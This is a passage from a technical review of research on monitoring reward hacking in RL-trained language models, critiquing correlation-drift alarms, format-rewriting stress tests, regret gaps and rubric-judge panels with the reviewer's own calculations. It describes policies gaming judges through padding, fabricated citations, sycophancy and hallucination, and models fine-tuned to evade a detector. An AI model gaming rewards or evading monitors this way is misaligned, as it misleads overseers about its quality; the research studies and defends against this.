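The published protocol reserves checkpoints 1–5 for calibration and starts monitoring at checkpoint 6, yet the alarms came at checkpoints 3 and 4. The protocol also specifies a sliding window of 50 checkpoints, but the runs had only ten. The paper and its appendices contain no explanation for either discrepancy.

The number 50 may come from an earlier paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), which studied agents in games and simulated control tasks, with no language models. Its correlation detector used a window of 50 timesteps and a fixed alarm threshold of 0.5. That doesn't explain how a 50-checkpoint window worked in a ten-checkpoint run.

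The alarm threshold can't have been calculated from checkpoints 1–5 of the same run, even in hindsight. In any set of five numbers, none can be more than 1.79 sample standard deviations from the mean, so none of those checkpoints could have crossed a two-standard-deviation threshold (own calculation). The baseline must have come from fewer checkpoints or from other runs.

A baseline from fewer than five checkpoints would be unreliable. If the true correlation never changed, a threshold based on checkpoints 1 and 2 would trigger a false alarm at checkpoint 3 about 17% of the time, and one based on checkpoints 1–3 would trigger one at checkpoint 4 about 11% of the time. Even with the protocol's five calibration checkpoints, about a quarter of runs with no true change would have a false alarm somewhere in checkpoints 6–10 (own calculations, assuming independent, normally distributed errors).

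The sample size is a bigger problem. Spread over 32 conditions and ten checkpoints, 1,200 pairs average 3.75 per cell, which is far too few to estimate a correlation. Pooling all the summarization pairs would give 30 per checkpoint. Even then, the drop from 0.84 to 0.61 would be only about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual 95% threshold (own calculation). The section on gold labels gives the number of pairs needed to detect this drop.

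The correlations may rest on more labels than 1,200, the only total the paper gives. The protocol calls for 100 human-audited samples during calibration, which would come to 3,200 for 32 separate runs. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the correlations. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with it, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) refer only to the appendix on reinforcement-learning agents for error bars, and acknowledge that they did not include the full instructions to annotators. The fall from 0.84 to 0.61 is therefore a plausible example of what a monitor might detect, but weak evidence about how early it would detect it.

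### Rewriting the format and keeping the content

A falling correlation doesn't identify what the policy is exploiting. The Evaluator Stress Test tries to find out by rewriting a response and having the judge score it again. For each response, Akter and colleagues made five format rewrites, for example by turning paragraphs into bullets or removing headers, while keeping the content the same and the token count within 5%. They also made five content rewrites, which paraphrase the response or extract its key information without changing the format. If J is the judge's score for response y, then

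Δ_format = J(y) − average J of the format rewrites,

Δ_content = J(y) − average J of the content rewrites,

G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high G means that the score depends more on format than on content. The test flags a response when G exceeds 0.6, a threshold tuned on responses that people had labelled.

In one of the paper's examples, a clear and concise summary has a Δ_format of 0.08 and a Δ_content of 0.15, which gives a G of 0.35, so the test does not flag it. A repetitive summary full of bullets and headers has a Δ_format of 0.31 and a Δ_content of −0.12, which gives a G of 1.63 (own calculations). The test correctly flags it, but 1.63 is outside the range of 0 to 1 in which G is supposed to lie.

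The formula breaks down when one of the differences is negative. If Δ_format were 0.10 instead of 0.31, G would be about −5 and the test would miss the response, even though changing the format lowered its score. A more robust rule would require Δ_format to be positive and more than 1.5 times Δ_content. This is equivalent to G > 0.6 when both differences are positive, and it also works when Δ_content is negative.

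The test also depends on the rewrites preserving meaning. Akter and colleagues accept a rewrite only if its sentence embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.85 with the original's, and a second model assigns a probability above 0.7 to each text implying the other. For summaries, the rewrite must also keep more than 80% of the key entities. About 94% of format rewrites and 92% of content rewrites pass. In samples of 100 rewrites per type, people judged 87% to be equivalent to the original.

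The test's false-positive rate is 6.2% when format rewrites pass these audits and 18.3% when they fail. Raising the thresholds to 0.90 and 0.85 increases precision, the share of flagged responses that really are gaming, from 74.2% to 80.1%. It also lowers recall, the share of gaming responses that the test flags, from 78.6% to 71.3%.

But applying the same audit to content rewrites undermines the comparison. A content rewrite that passes has nearly the same meaning as the original, so Δ_content measures sensitivity to wording, not to quality. A perfect judge that ignored wording and format would score both kinds of rewrite almost the same as the originals, and G would be a ratio of two noise terms. Measuring whether the judge responds to quality would require rewrites that remove or corrupt facts, which the audit is designed to reject.

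Akter and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. When G exceeds 0.6, the judge's score should exceed the human score by at least 1.5 × Δ_content − 0.15, apart from a term for audit failures. For the repetitive summary, this bound is −0.33 (own calculation), so the human score could still be higher than the judge's. The proof also requires that the judge not underrate the reformatted response, but the paper doesn't list this assumption.

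### What each detector catches

The full system combines the correlation detector, the rewriting test and a third detector that looks for correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues compare methods by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The full system scores 0.734, correlation tracking without the rewriting test scores 0.694, and a detector that uses only length scores 0.534. The 0.694 may include the reasoning detector, because the precision and recall given for correlation tracking are identical to those for the full system with only the rewriting test removed.

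If 17.1% of the 1,200 responses involve gaming, that is about 205 responses. The ensemble detects about 154 of them and wrongly flags 61 others. Without the rewriting test, it detects about 145 and wrongly flags 68 (own calculation). The rewriting test's contribution is therefore small, and it is uncertain because each recall has a standard error of about three percentage points. Comparing both methods on the same responses makes the estimated difference somewhat more precise.

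The abstract's figures of 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall match the result for summarization with the GPT-4 judge. Across all tasks, the ensemble has 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall. Results for the 32 separate conditions are much less certain, since each condition would average only six or seven gaming responses. Missing one more of these responses would lower a condition's recall by about 15 points.

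The detectors differ more clearly in the kinds of exploit they find. Akter and colleagues constructed three sets of 150 exploits that survive reformatting and measured the recall of each method:

| Exploit | Rewriting test | Correlation tracking | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident hallucination | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user regardless of the facts | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
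| Fabricated citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The rewriting test does badly on hallucinations and fabricated citations because removing the bullets from a response doesn't remove an invented source. Correlation tracking can be used without knowing what the exploit is, so it can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test. But the table gives only recall, so it doesn't show how many honest responses correlation tracking would flag in these settings. Akter and colleagues also don't explain how they used a correlation, which describes a set of responses, to classify individual ones.

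They argue that exploits that survive reformatting must cause a divergence the correlation tracker detects. This holds only if the exploit affects some responses more than others. If a policy flatters the user equally in every response and the judge adds two points each time, neither the judge's ranking nor the correlation changes. The proxy–gold gap would still widen, as in the earlier flattery example.

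Akter and colleagues also used the detectors to change training. When the detectors flagged more than 10% of a sample, the team penalized the flagged responses, randomized the judge or filtered the data. With these interventions, the human win rate was 60.4%, compared with 52.1% without them and 54.2% with extra compute alone. But using a diagnostic in training puts it under optimization pressure. When the team fine-tuned models to evade the rewriting test, its precision fell from 74.2% to 65.9% and recall from 78.6% to 68.7%.

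### Correcting for imperfect rewrites

A language model asked to change one property of a text usually changes others too. For example, it may fix typos while removing headers, and the judge may reward the corrected spelling. The rewrite passes the audit because its meaning is unchanged, but Δ_format now includes the effect of fixing the typos.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice, first to change the property and then to change it back. They then compare the two rewrites and leave out the original. Because both texts have been through the rewriter, its incidental changes should cancel out on average.

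Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method on a property that shouldn't affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the reward at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the reward by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as they added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly biased.

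For several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with the double-rewriting correction than in a simple comparison of long and short responses. The appendix includes eight randomly chosen answers to general questions, with rewards before and after each rewrite. Across these eight, the estimated reward gain from greater length averages 0.019 with single rewriting but only 0.002 with double rewriting (own calculation). The eight answers illustrate how much the correction can change the result, but they are too few for a reliable estimate.

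For example, the reward for one answer about solid-state drives rose from 0.134 to 0.174 when GPT-4o made it longer, and was still 0.163 after GPT-4o shortened it again. Most of the gain may have come from better writing or formatting. But the shortened version may also still have been longer than the original, in which case the double-rewrite estimate covers a smaller difference in length. Evaluators should record the length of every version and divide the change in reward by the change in length.

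Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting is unbiased if the incidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the property being studied. Length may violate the first condition, because lengthening an answer tends to add examples and shortening it tends to remove them.

The method measures only what the reward model favours. To detect decoupling, an evaluator can also have people rate both rewrites. For headings, let y₁ be the rewrite with more headings and y₀ the one with fewer. At each checkpoint, calculate

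effect on proxy = average of J(y₁) − J(y₀),

effect on gold = average of H(y₁) − H(y₀),

where H is the human score. If the effect on the proxy stays positive while the effect on gold falls to zero, adding headings still raises the reward but no longer improves the answer. These pairs do the opposite of feature-matched pairs, which keep the number of headings the same and compare quality.

A feature's effect on gold can differ from the feature–gold slope. If a policy uses headings mainly in its best answers, the slope will be positive even if the headings add nothing. Rewriting isolates the effect of headings, but GPT-4o writes those headings, and they may be more useful than the policy's own. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 processing 25,000 film reviews twice, so human ratings would account for most of the expense.

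### Feature–gold correlation from the same labels

Akter and colleagues tracked the correlation between the proxy (the judge's score) and gold (the human score). This correlation doesn't involve any particular feature, so it can fall without decoupling, and decoupling can occur when it falls only slightly. The constructed cases below show this for headings. In each case, the judge's score is the human score plus a bonus for headings and random error.

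| Change between checkpoints | Judge–human correlation | Headings–human correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Use of headings becomes more varied, but was never related to quality | 0.84 → 0.61 | 0 → 0 |
| Headings stop going with quality, but the judge still rewards them | 0.85 → 0.77 | 0.50 → 0 |
| Quality varies half as much between responses | 0.84 → 0.61 | 0 → 0 |
| Every response gains two judge points through flattery | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0 → 0 |

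Decoupling occurs only when headings stop correlating with quality (own calculations). In that case the judge–human correlation falls just from 0.85 to 0.77, about half the drop that triggered the alarm for the GPT-4 judge. The size of the drop depends on how strongly the judge rewards headings. Here the judge's bonus for headings has half the standard deviation of the human scores.

Halving the variation in quality lowers the correlation from 0.84 to 0.61 even though the judge is as accurate as before. This is the range restriction described earlier, now affecting the gold score. Akter and colleagues don't report how much human scores varied at each checkpoint, so range restriction could have caused some of the decline.

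The same human labels can provide the feature–gold slope at almost no extra cost, because a program can count the headings in responses that people have already rated. For two responses to one prompt from the same checkpoint, let x be the difference in the number of headings and h the difference in human score. Taking differences removes the effect of the prompt, and the slope across pairs is

slope = Σxh / Σx².

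Replacing h with the difference in judge score gives the slope for the proxy. In this made-up example, the judge's preferences stay the same between an early and a late checkpoint:

| Extra headings | Judge score difference, both checkpoints | Human score difference, early | Human score difference, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | +4 | +2 | 0 |

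The judge's slope is 1.06 points per heading at both checkpoints. The human slope falls from 0.72 to −0.06, so the headings have decoupled from quality. Four pairs are far too few in practice, but the calculation is the same for any number.

If all conditions were combined, this method would have an average of 120 of the 1,200 annotated pairs per checkpoint. A correlation from 120 pairs has a standard error of about 0.09, which is small enough to detect a large change in how headings relate to quality if the relation is similar across tasks and models. The paper doesn't specify whether both responses in a pair came from the same checkpoint. If one came from a fixed reference model, the regression would need an intercept to account for the average difference in quality between the two models, and the slope would partly reflect the reference model's use of headings.

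## A legal question-answering model trained on surface features

In Akter and colleagues' experiment, the judge agreed well with human raters at first, so the correlation had room to fall. A reward can also have no relation to quality from the start. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a reward for sounding like a lawyer. They took yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and told the model to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward was

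proxy = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × words.

Each term is the distance of a count from its average in 24 responses by the untrained model, in standard deviations, with a maximum of 3 in either direction. Correctness had no weight. Sahoo and Shenk only logged it, as a gold score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a response without an answer line. Training ran for 476 steps, each with eight responses to each of four prompts. They then tested the model on 320 other questions:

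| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with no answer counted as wrong | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Properly formatted answers | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Mean length (words) | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

Accuracy fell on every task. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Sampling error can't explain the drop, though the result comes from a single training run.

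Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that never answering is the best strategy when the reward doesn't penalize it. But they assume that adding an answer line doesn't change the surface features, in which case a long response earns the same reward with or without one. The 256-token response limit is a more direct explanation for the missing answers. The reward rises with length up to 308 words, or roughly 400 tokens (own calculation). Because the answer comes last, a response cut off at the limit loses it. Mean length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to exactly 256 at the end. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate truncation from a learned tendency not to answer without retesting the model with a higher limit.

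Rewarding surface features can also improve accuracy. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with a reward for format and length alone. The length bonus was highest for responses at half the maximum length and fell for longer ones. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% when they rewarded correct answers. When they moved the peak to the maximum length, responses quickly grew to that limit and were cut off.

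### The rolling correlation and the regret gap

Sahoo and Shenk monitored the run with two formulas. The first is the correlation between proxy reward and gold score over a moving window:

GDM(t) = corr(proxy, gold) over the latest 128 responses.

GDM stands for Goodhart Divergence Metric, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A healthy reward should give a value near 1, and an exploited one should give a value near or below 0. The window covers only four training steps, or 16 prompts.

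The regret gap compares how far the two scores have moved since the start. If P and G are the smoothed proxy reward and gold score, then

RG(t) = [P(t) − P(0)] − α[G(t) − G(0)],

α = cov(P, G) / var(G), fitted on the first 10% of the run.

The constant α is the number of points the proxy rises for each one-point rise in the gold score during this warm-up. If the proxy rises by two points, α is 2, and the regret gap stays at zero as long as that rate holds.

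At the end of training, the rolling correlation was −0.020 and the regret gap was 1.097. With 128 independent responses, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.09 (own calculation), so −0.020 is no evidence of a negative relation, and Sahoo and Shenk don't claim one. The true standard error is larger because responses to the same prompt are not independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites work in which allowing for repeated answers to the same question more than tripled the standard error. If the increase were that large here, even a correlation of 0.5 might not be distinguishable from zero in this window.

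### No initial correlation to lose

The rolling correlation stayed near zero throughout the run and often dipped below it. Higher rewards did not go with better answers even early in training, so there was no change point to find. Akter and colleagues' alarm would have set its baseline at zero during calibration and would not have gone off while accuracy collapsed.

Laidlaw and colleagues count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward at the start. For example, optimizing the exact negative of the true reward would make the policy worse, but they wouldn't call that reward hacking. The legal reward seems to have been a bad target from the start. Before training, responses with higher surface-feature scores, which mostly reflected length, were slightly less likely to be correct.

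A monitor can catch this case by testing whether the reward's initial correlation with quality differs from zero before training begins. The 24 responses used to standardize the reward are too few for this test because the standard error would be 0.22. With 320 responses, it would be 0.056, so a correlation above about 0.11 would be distinguishable from zero (own calculations). If the initial correlation is not distinguishable from zero, tracking it during training is pointless.

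### Length at the token limit

By the end of training, most responses were the same length, 256 tokens. The reported confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation of length fell from about 61 words to 24 (own calculation). Some of the remaining spread probably comes from variation in how many words fit into 256 tokens. Range restriction of this size would reduce a length–gold correlation of 0.30 to about 0.12 (own calculation).

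The recorded lengths are also misleading. A response cut off at 256 tokens has the same recorded length whether it would have continued for another 20 tokens or another 500. Correcting the correlation for the smaller spread can't recover the difference.

Sahoo and Shenk's measure of surface style failed for this reason. Their Confidence Theater Score combines citations, legal terms and length on a scale from 0 to 1, but length dominates, and one more citation changes the score's log-odds by less than 0.04. After training, nearly all responses scored about 0.99, whether they were right or wrong. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic shouldn't be built from the same features as the reward it monitors.

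The proxy reward kept varying. It rose by about 1.5 points between the start and the second half of the run, and added length explains only about 0.4 points of that rise (own calculation). The rest came from citations and legal terms, which the token limit constrained less. So although saturation made the length-based measures unusable, it can't fully explain the near-zero correlation between proxy and gold.

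An evaluator should plot the share of responses that reach the length limit next to mean length. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) flags any run with more than 5% of test responses truncated. Developers can also make responses less likely to reach the limit. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system for language models, adds a penalty that grows with length over an interval near the maximum. This would keep lengths more varied, though it also penalizes long but sound reasoning.

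### Missing answers in the gold score

The apparent effect of training depends on how the gold score treats a missing answer. The last two rows are own calculations from the reported counts:

| Treatment of a missing answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Counted as wrong | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Scored 0, between −1 and +1 | +0.100 | +0.034 |
| Counted as right | 0.600 | 0.963 |

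Both diagnostics used the version that scores a missing answer as 0. On that scale, a model that answers at chance and a model that never answers both average zero. The trained model's accuracy fell by 43 points, but its average gold score fell by only 0.066. The flat gold curve in the training logs therefore doesn't show that quality held steady.

The same choice can hide a relation between length and quality. In a constructed batch, half the responses reach the limit and contain no answer, and the other half stop at 150 tokens and are right 55.6% of the time. The correlation between length and gold is −0.62 if missing answers count as wrong, but −0.08 if they are scored as 0 on the signed scale (own calculations). The first value would trigger an alarm, but the second is within the sampling error of a 128-response window.

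Leaving out missing answers makes the trained model look better than the original. Its accuracy of 0.657 comes from 23 correct answers out of 35, with a 95% interval of 49% to 79%. The trained model also answered different questions than the original. Two of the 16 tasks supplied 18 of the 35 answers, and the original model was relatively good at one of them. With the same mix of tasks, the original model's accuracy would have been about 0.585 instead of 0.556 (own calculation), which removes more than a quarter of the apparent gain. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the trained model answered only five of them. In an earlier abstract, Sahoo and Shenk presented the rise to 0.657 as evidence that the model had kept its ability and learned to withhold answers, but the full paper describes it as weak evidence.

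Overall accuracy is the share of questions answered multiplied by accuracy among those answered, here 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072. Neither factor is a safe gold score on its own, because one can rise while the other falls. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this in math training, in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. At the start, about 40% of responses exceeded the token limit. During the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose because fewer responses were cut off, but accuracy among complete responses dropped sharply. In another run, they excluded truncated responses from the training signal. Accuracy among complete responses then improved, but truncation increased and overall accuracy declined, which He and colleagues regard as a form of reward hacking. When they tested that model with a limit high enough to avoid most truncation, its accuracy was no better than before.

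When comparing GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, Chaudhry handled truncation by assuming the worst case for GRPO. He counted every truncated GRPO response as wrong and every truncated response from the other method as right. GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points on the main test. On a harder test, where 20% to 55% of GRPO responses were truncated, he drew no conclusion. With a 256-token limit, the legal model left 89% of questions unanswered, so its accuracy under a higher limit could in principle be anywhere from 0.072 to 0.963. The collapse is real for anyone using the model with the 256-token limit, but the experiment can't show whether its legal reasoning got worse.

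Missing values also distorted the citation check. Sahoo and Shenk's Citation Plausibility Rate is the share of a response's citations that have a plausible form, averaged over responses, and a response without any recognizable citation scores 0. These zeros explain the low average of 0.107 after training, since all 12 case names the program extracted had passed the check. The earlier abstract incorrectly described 89.3% of citations as implausible hallucinations. Passing means little because the check requires only that each party's name has at least three letters, and telling real cases from invented ones requires a legal database.

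### Early accuracy and the warm-up period

Sahoo and Shenk also measured accuracy at three early checkpoints, on the set of 84 questions:

| Training step | Accuracy | Correct answers | 95% interval (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.500 | 42 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.440 | 37 | 0.34 to 0.55 |
| 45 | 0.333 | 28 | 0.24 to 0.44 |

Neither individual drop is significant. Treating the checkpoints as independent samples, the drop from step 15 to step 45 is 2.2 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.03 (own calculation). The intervals are Wilson intervals, which are fairly reliable in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual normal approximation tends to make error bars too small on tests of this size, but at these accuracies the two methods give almost the same intervals.

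Because all three checkpoints answered the same questions, a better test would compare them question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. The net loss of 14 correct answers is significant at the 95% level if no more than 50 questions changed between right and wrong. About 42 would change if results at the two checkpoints were unrelated, and fewer with the usual consistency between checkpoints (own calculations). The early decline is therefore probably real, and comparing mean accuracy on just 84 questions could have revealed a problem in the first tenth of training, which the rolling correlation never did.

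The share of questions answered was even easier to measure, since a program can compute it from training responses without gold labels. If accuracy among answered questions was still 54.2% at step 45, that share had already dropped from 90% to about 61%. Even if all eight responses to a prompt always agreed on whether to answer, a drop of that size would be nearly four standard errors in a window of 16 prompts (own calculations).

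The early decline in accuracy also undermines the regret gap, whose formula assumes that proxy and gold rise together during a warm-up of about 48 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy fell.

If gold falls during the warm-up, α can be negative, and later falls in gold then reduce the regret gap. Suppose α is −1 and the proxy has risen by 1.5 points. The gap is 1.5 if gold hasn't changed, but 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 if gold has fallen by 0.5, so the worse policy scores better (own calculation). If α is near zero, the gap is simply the rise in proxy reward and contains no information about quality. Sahoo and Shenk don't report α. Since the signed gold score changed so little, the final value of 1.097 probably reflects mostly the proxy's rise.

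Noise can distort the regret gap even when the assumption is true. Suppose a healthy run gains 3 proxy points for every gold point throughout, and gold rises by 0.1 during the warm-up. Averaged over 128 responses, the signed gold score has a standard error of about 0.08, which hides most of that rise and shrinks the fitted α from 3 to about 0.3. By the time gold has risen by 0.5 and the proxy by 1.5, the regret gap is about 1.3 instead of 0 (own calculations, assuming independent responses). A healthy run could therefore end with a larger regret gap than the legal model's. Before fitting α, an evaluator should check that gold has risen by clearly more than its sampling error, because otherwise the warm-up data can't provide a reliable exchange rate.

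## Rubric-trained models scored by independent judges

The legal questions had correct answers, so a program could supply the gold score. Open-ended questions have no answer key, and human ratings at every checkpoint are expensive, so researchers often use a stronger model as the gold scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this approach to measure how quality changes as a policy optimizes a learned reward. Quality rose and then fell, and studies of newer training methods have since looked for the same curve.

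### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained and tested smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using PPO with no KL penalty. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold score peaked and declined.

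If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants. Larger proxies had a smaller β and about the same α. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak (own derivation):

α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1).

The gain reaches its maximum of βd* at d* and returns to zero at about 2.7 times d*. The curve is flat near the peak, so a policy 20% below or above d* still has about 98% of the maximum gain, but a policy at twice d* has only 61%. The next section covers rules for deciding that a peak has passed.

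In principle, the formula can predict the peak in advance. Dividing both sides by d gives R/d = α − β log d, which is a straight line in log d, so two checkpoints are enough to fit it. If the gold score has gained 1.00 standard deviations at d = 1 and 1.445 at d = 2, then α = 1, β = 0.4 and the predicted peak is at d = 4.5. But an error of 0.1 in the second gain, about one standard error with 100 responses, changes the prediction to 3.1 or 7.7 (own calculations). Gao and colleagues also warn that the formula probably doesn't hold near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, so the earliest checkpoints are the least suitable for forecasting.

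The gap between proxy and gold scores can widen even when the policy hasn't started exploiting the reward. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores also selects for positive noise. When the gold score and the noise have equal variance, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute falls in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as unusually long answers.

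The curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, fitted the same formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4 win rates as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticizes earlier work for taking the proxy as given, without examining how much divergence its preference data can support.

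### Rubric rewards and a stronger judge

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as "lists at least three symptoms". An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. Because the criteria are explicit, rubrics look harder to exploit than a single overall score.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini to supply the reward. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to separate test prompts (1,000 medical and 368 scientific). Claude graded only the checkpoints because it costs about 20 times more per token.

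In the medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score on the same test prompts climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points, which implies a final gold score of about 28%. In the science run, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell 21.5 points by step 600.

The fall in science scores is far outside sampling error. It would be nearly six standard errors even if scores varied as much as a 0–100% scale allows. The medical fall of about 3 points is less certain. If scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points, the fall is about 2.4 standard errors (own calculations). The peak is also the highest of 30 evaluations, so it is probably partly due to luck. But using the same prompts each time cancels some of the noise, and the average over steps 400–600 was also low, at 28.2%.

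Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the decline by dropping a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. They scored all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable.

| 8B run | Peak gold | Mean gold, steps 400–600 | Mean proxy–gold gap, steps 400–600 | Mean training reward, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 | 98.0% |
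| Medical, half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 97.6% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 | 94.8% |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 | 95.7% |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. The gold score in the science run still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The difference between runs is barely visible in the training reward.

The medical gains may also be smaller than the variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the rubric dropped, and its late gold score averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other. Without dropout it averaged 23.2%, so one run shows a gain of 3 points and the other shows none. The 7-point gain in science is larger than this difference, but it also comes from comparing single runs.

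The science run has a problem also seen with the legal model. Late in training without dropout, every response reached the length limit, so part of the 21.5-point fall could come from answers being cut off before they covered the required points. However, Yang and colleagues describe these responses as repeated headers and placeholder lists, which would lower quality at any limit.

### A panel of three judges

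A single gold judge can make mistakes that other judges wouldn't. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The three come from different model families, although OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and the study's two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. The study isn't fully independent of *Rubric Dropout*, because the two share a source of rubrics, a training judge and an author.

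Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two causes of divergence. In a verifier failure, the training judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. In a rubric limitation, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something important.

To measure verifier failure, they compared successive checkpoints, 25 steps apart, on 300 test prompts. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% without an upward trend.

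The level of this rate is hard to interpret because the rate can be high even when the policy hasn't changed. Suppose a response always meets 40 of 100 criteria, and the judge credits each of these 95% of the time but also wrongly credits each of the other 60 criteria 20% of the time. If these errors vary independently between checkpoints, each checkpoint will have an average of 1.9 correct and 9.6 incorrect new credits, which makes the exploitation rate 83% (own calculation). An evaluator can measure this baseline by grading two samples from the same checkpoint. A rise during training is better evidence than the level, but the rate can also rise because real improvement has stopped, leaving mostly judge errors among the new credits.

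Results were similar on HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics and a different grader, GPT-4.1. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Assuming the same spread of 30 points, the drop is only about 1.1 standard errors, while the final difference between the two runs is about 2.9 (own calculations).

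### Which criteria the policy exploits

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the error, using GPT-5.4 to describe each failure:

| Error by the training judge | Share |
|---|---|
| Credits a criterion with several parts when the response meets only some | 36.0% |
| Treats something the response only implies as if it were stated | 34.6% |
| Accepts a related concept or topic in place of the specific claim | 29.4% |

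This mix of errors barely changed during training and was nearly the same for both training judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. Training increased the number of errors without producing new kinds. This makes monitoring easier, since a list of the judge's errors at the first checkpoint would have covered most of the later ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the study documents such failures but overlooks their causes.

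The rubrics reward adding content. Criteria that require something to be present carry 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carry only 8.6%. In the medical run with the strong judge, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The same three frontier models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it, to test whether the answers had improved overall. On the 432 prompts where neither comparison was a tie, the majority of judges preferred the trained model 86% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the original 82% of the time without it. These percentages are calculated here from the paper's counts; its text gives 85.8% and 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness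 rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubric-free instructions partly favour this result because they make conciseness one of five dimensions and require judges to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That may still be a sensible standard for medical advice. Without the rubric, the original model's lead was much narrower on HealthBench prompts, where it won 57% of untied comparisons (own calculation).

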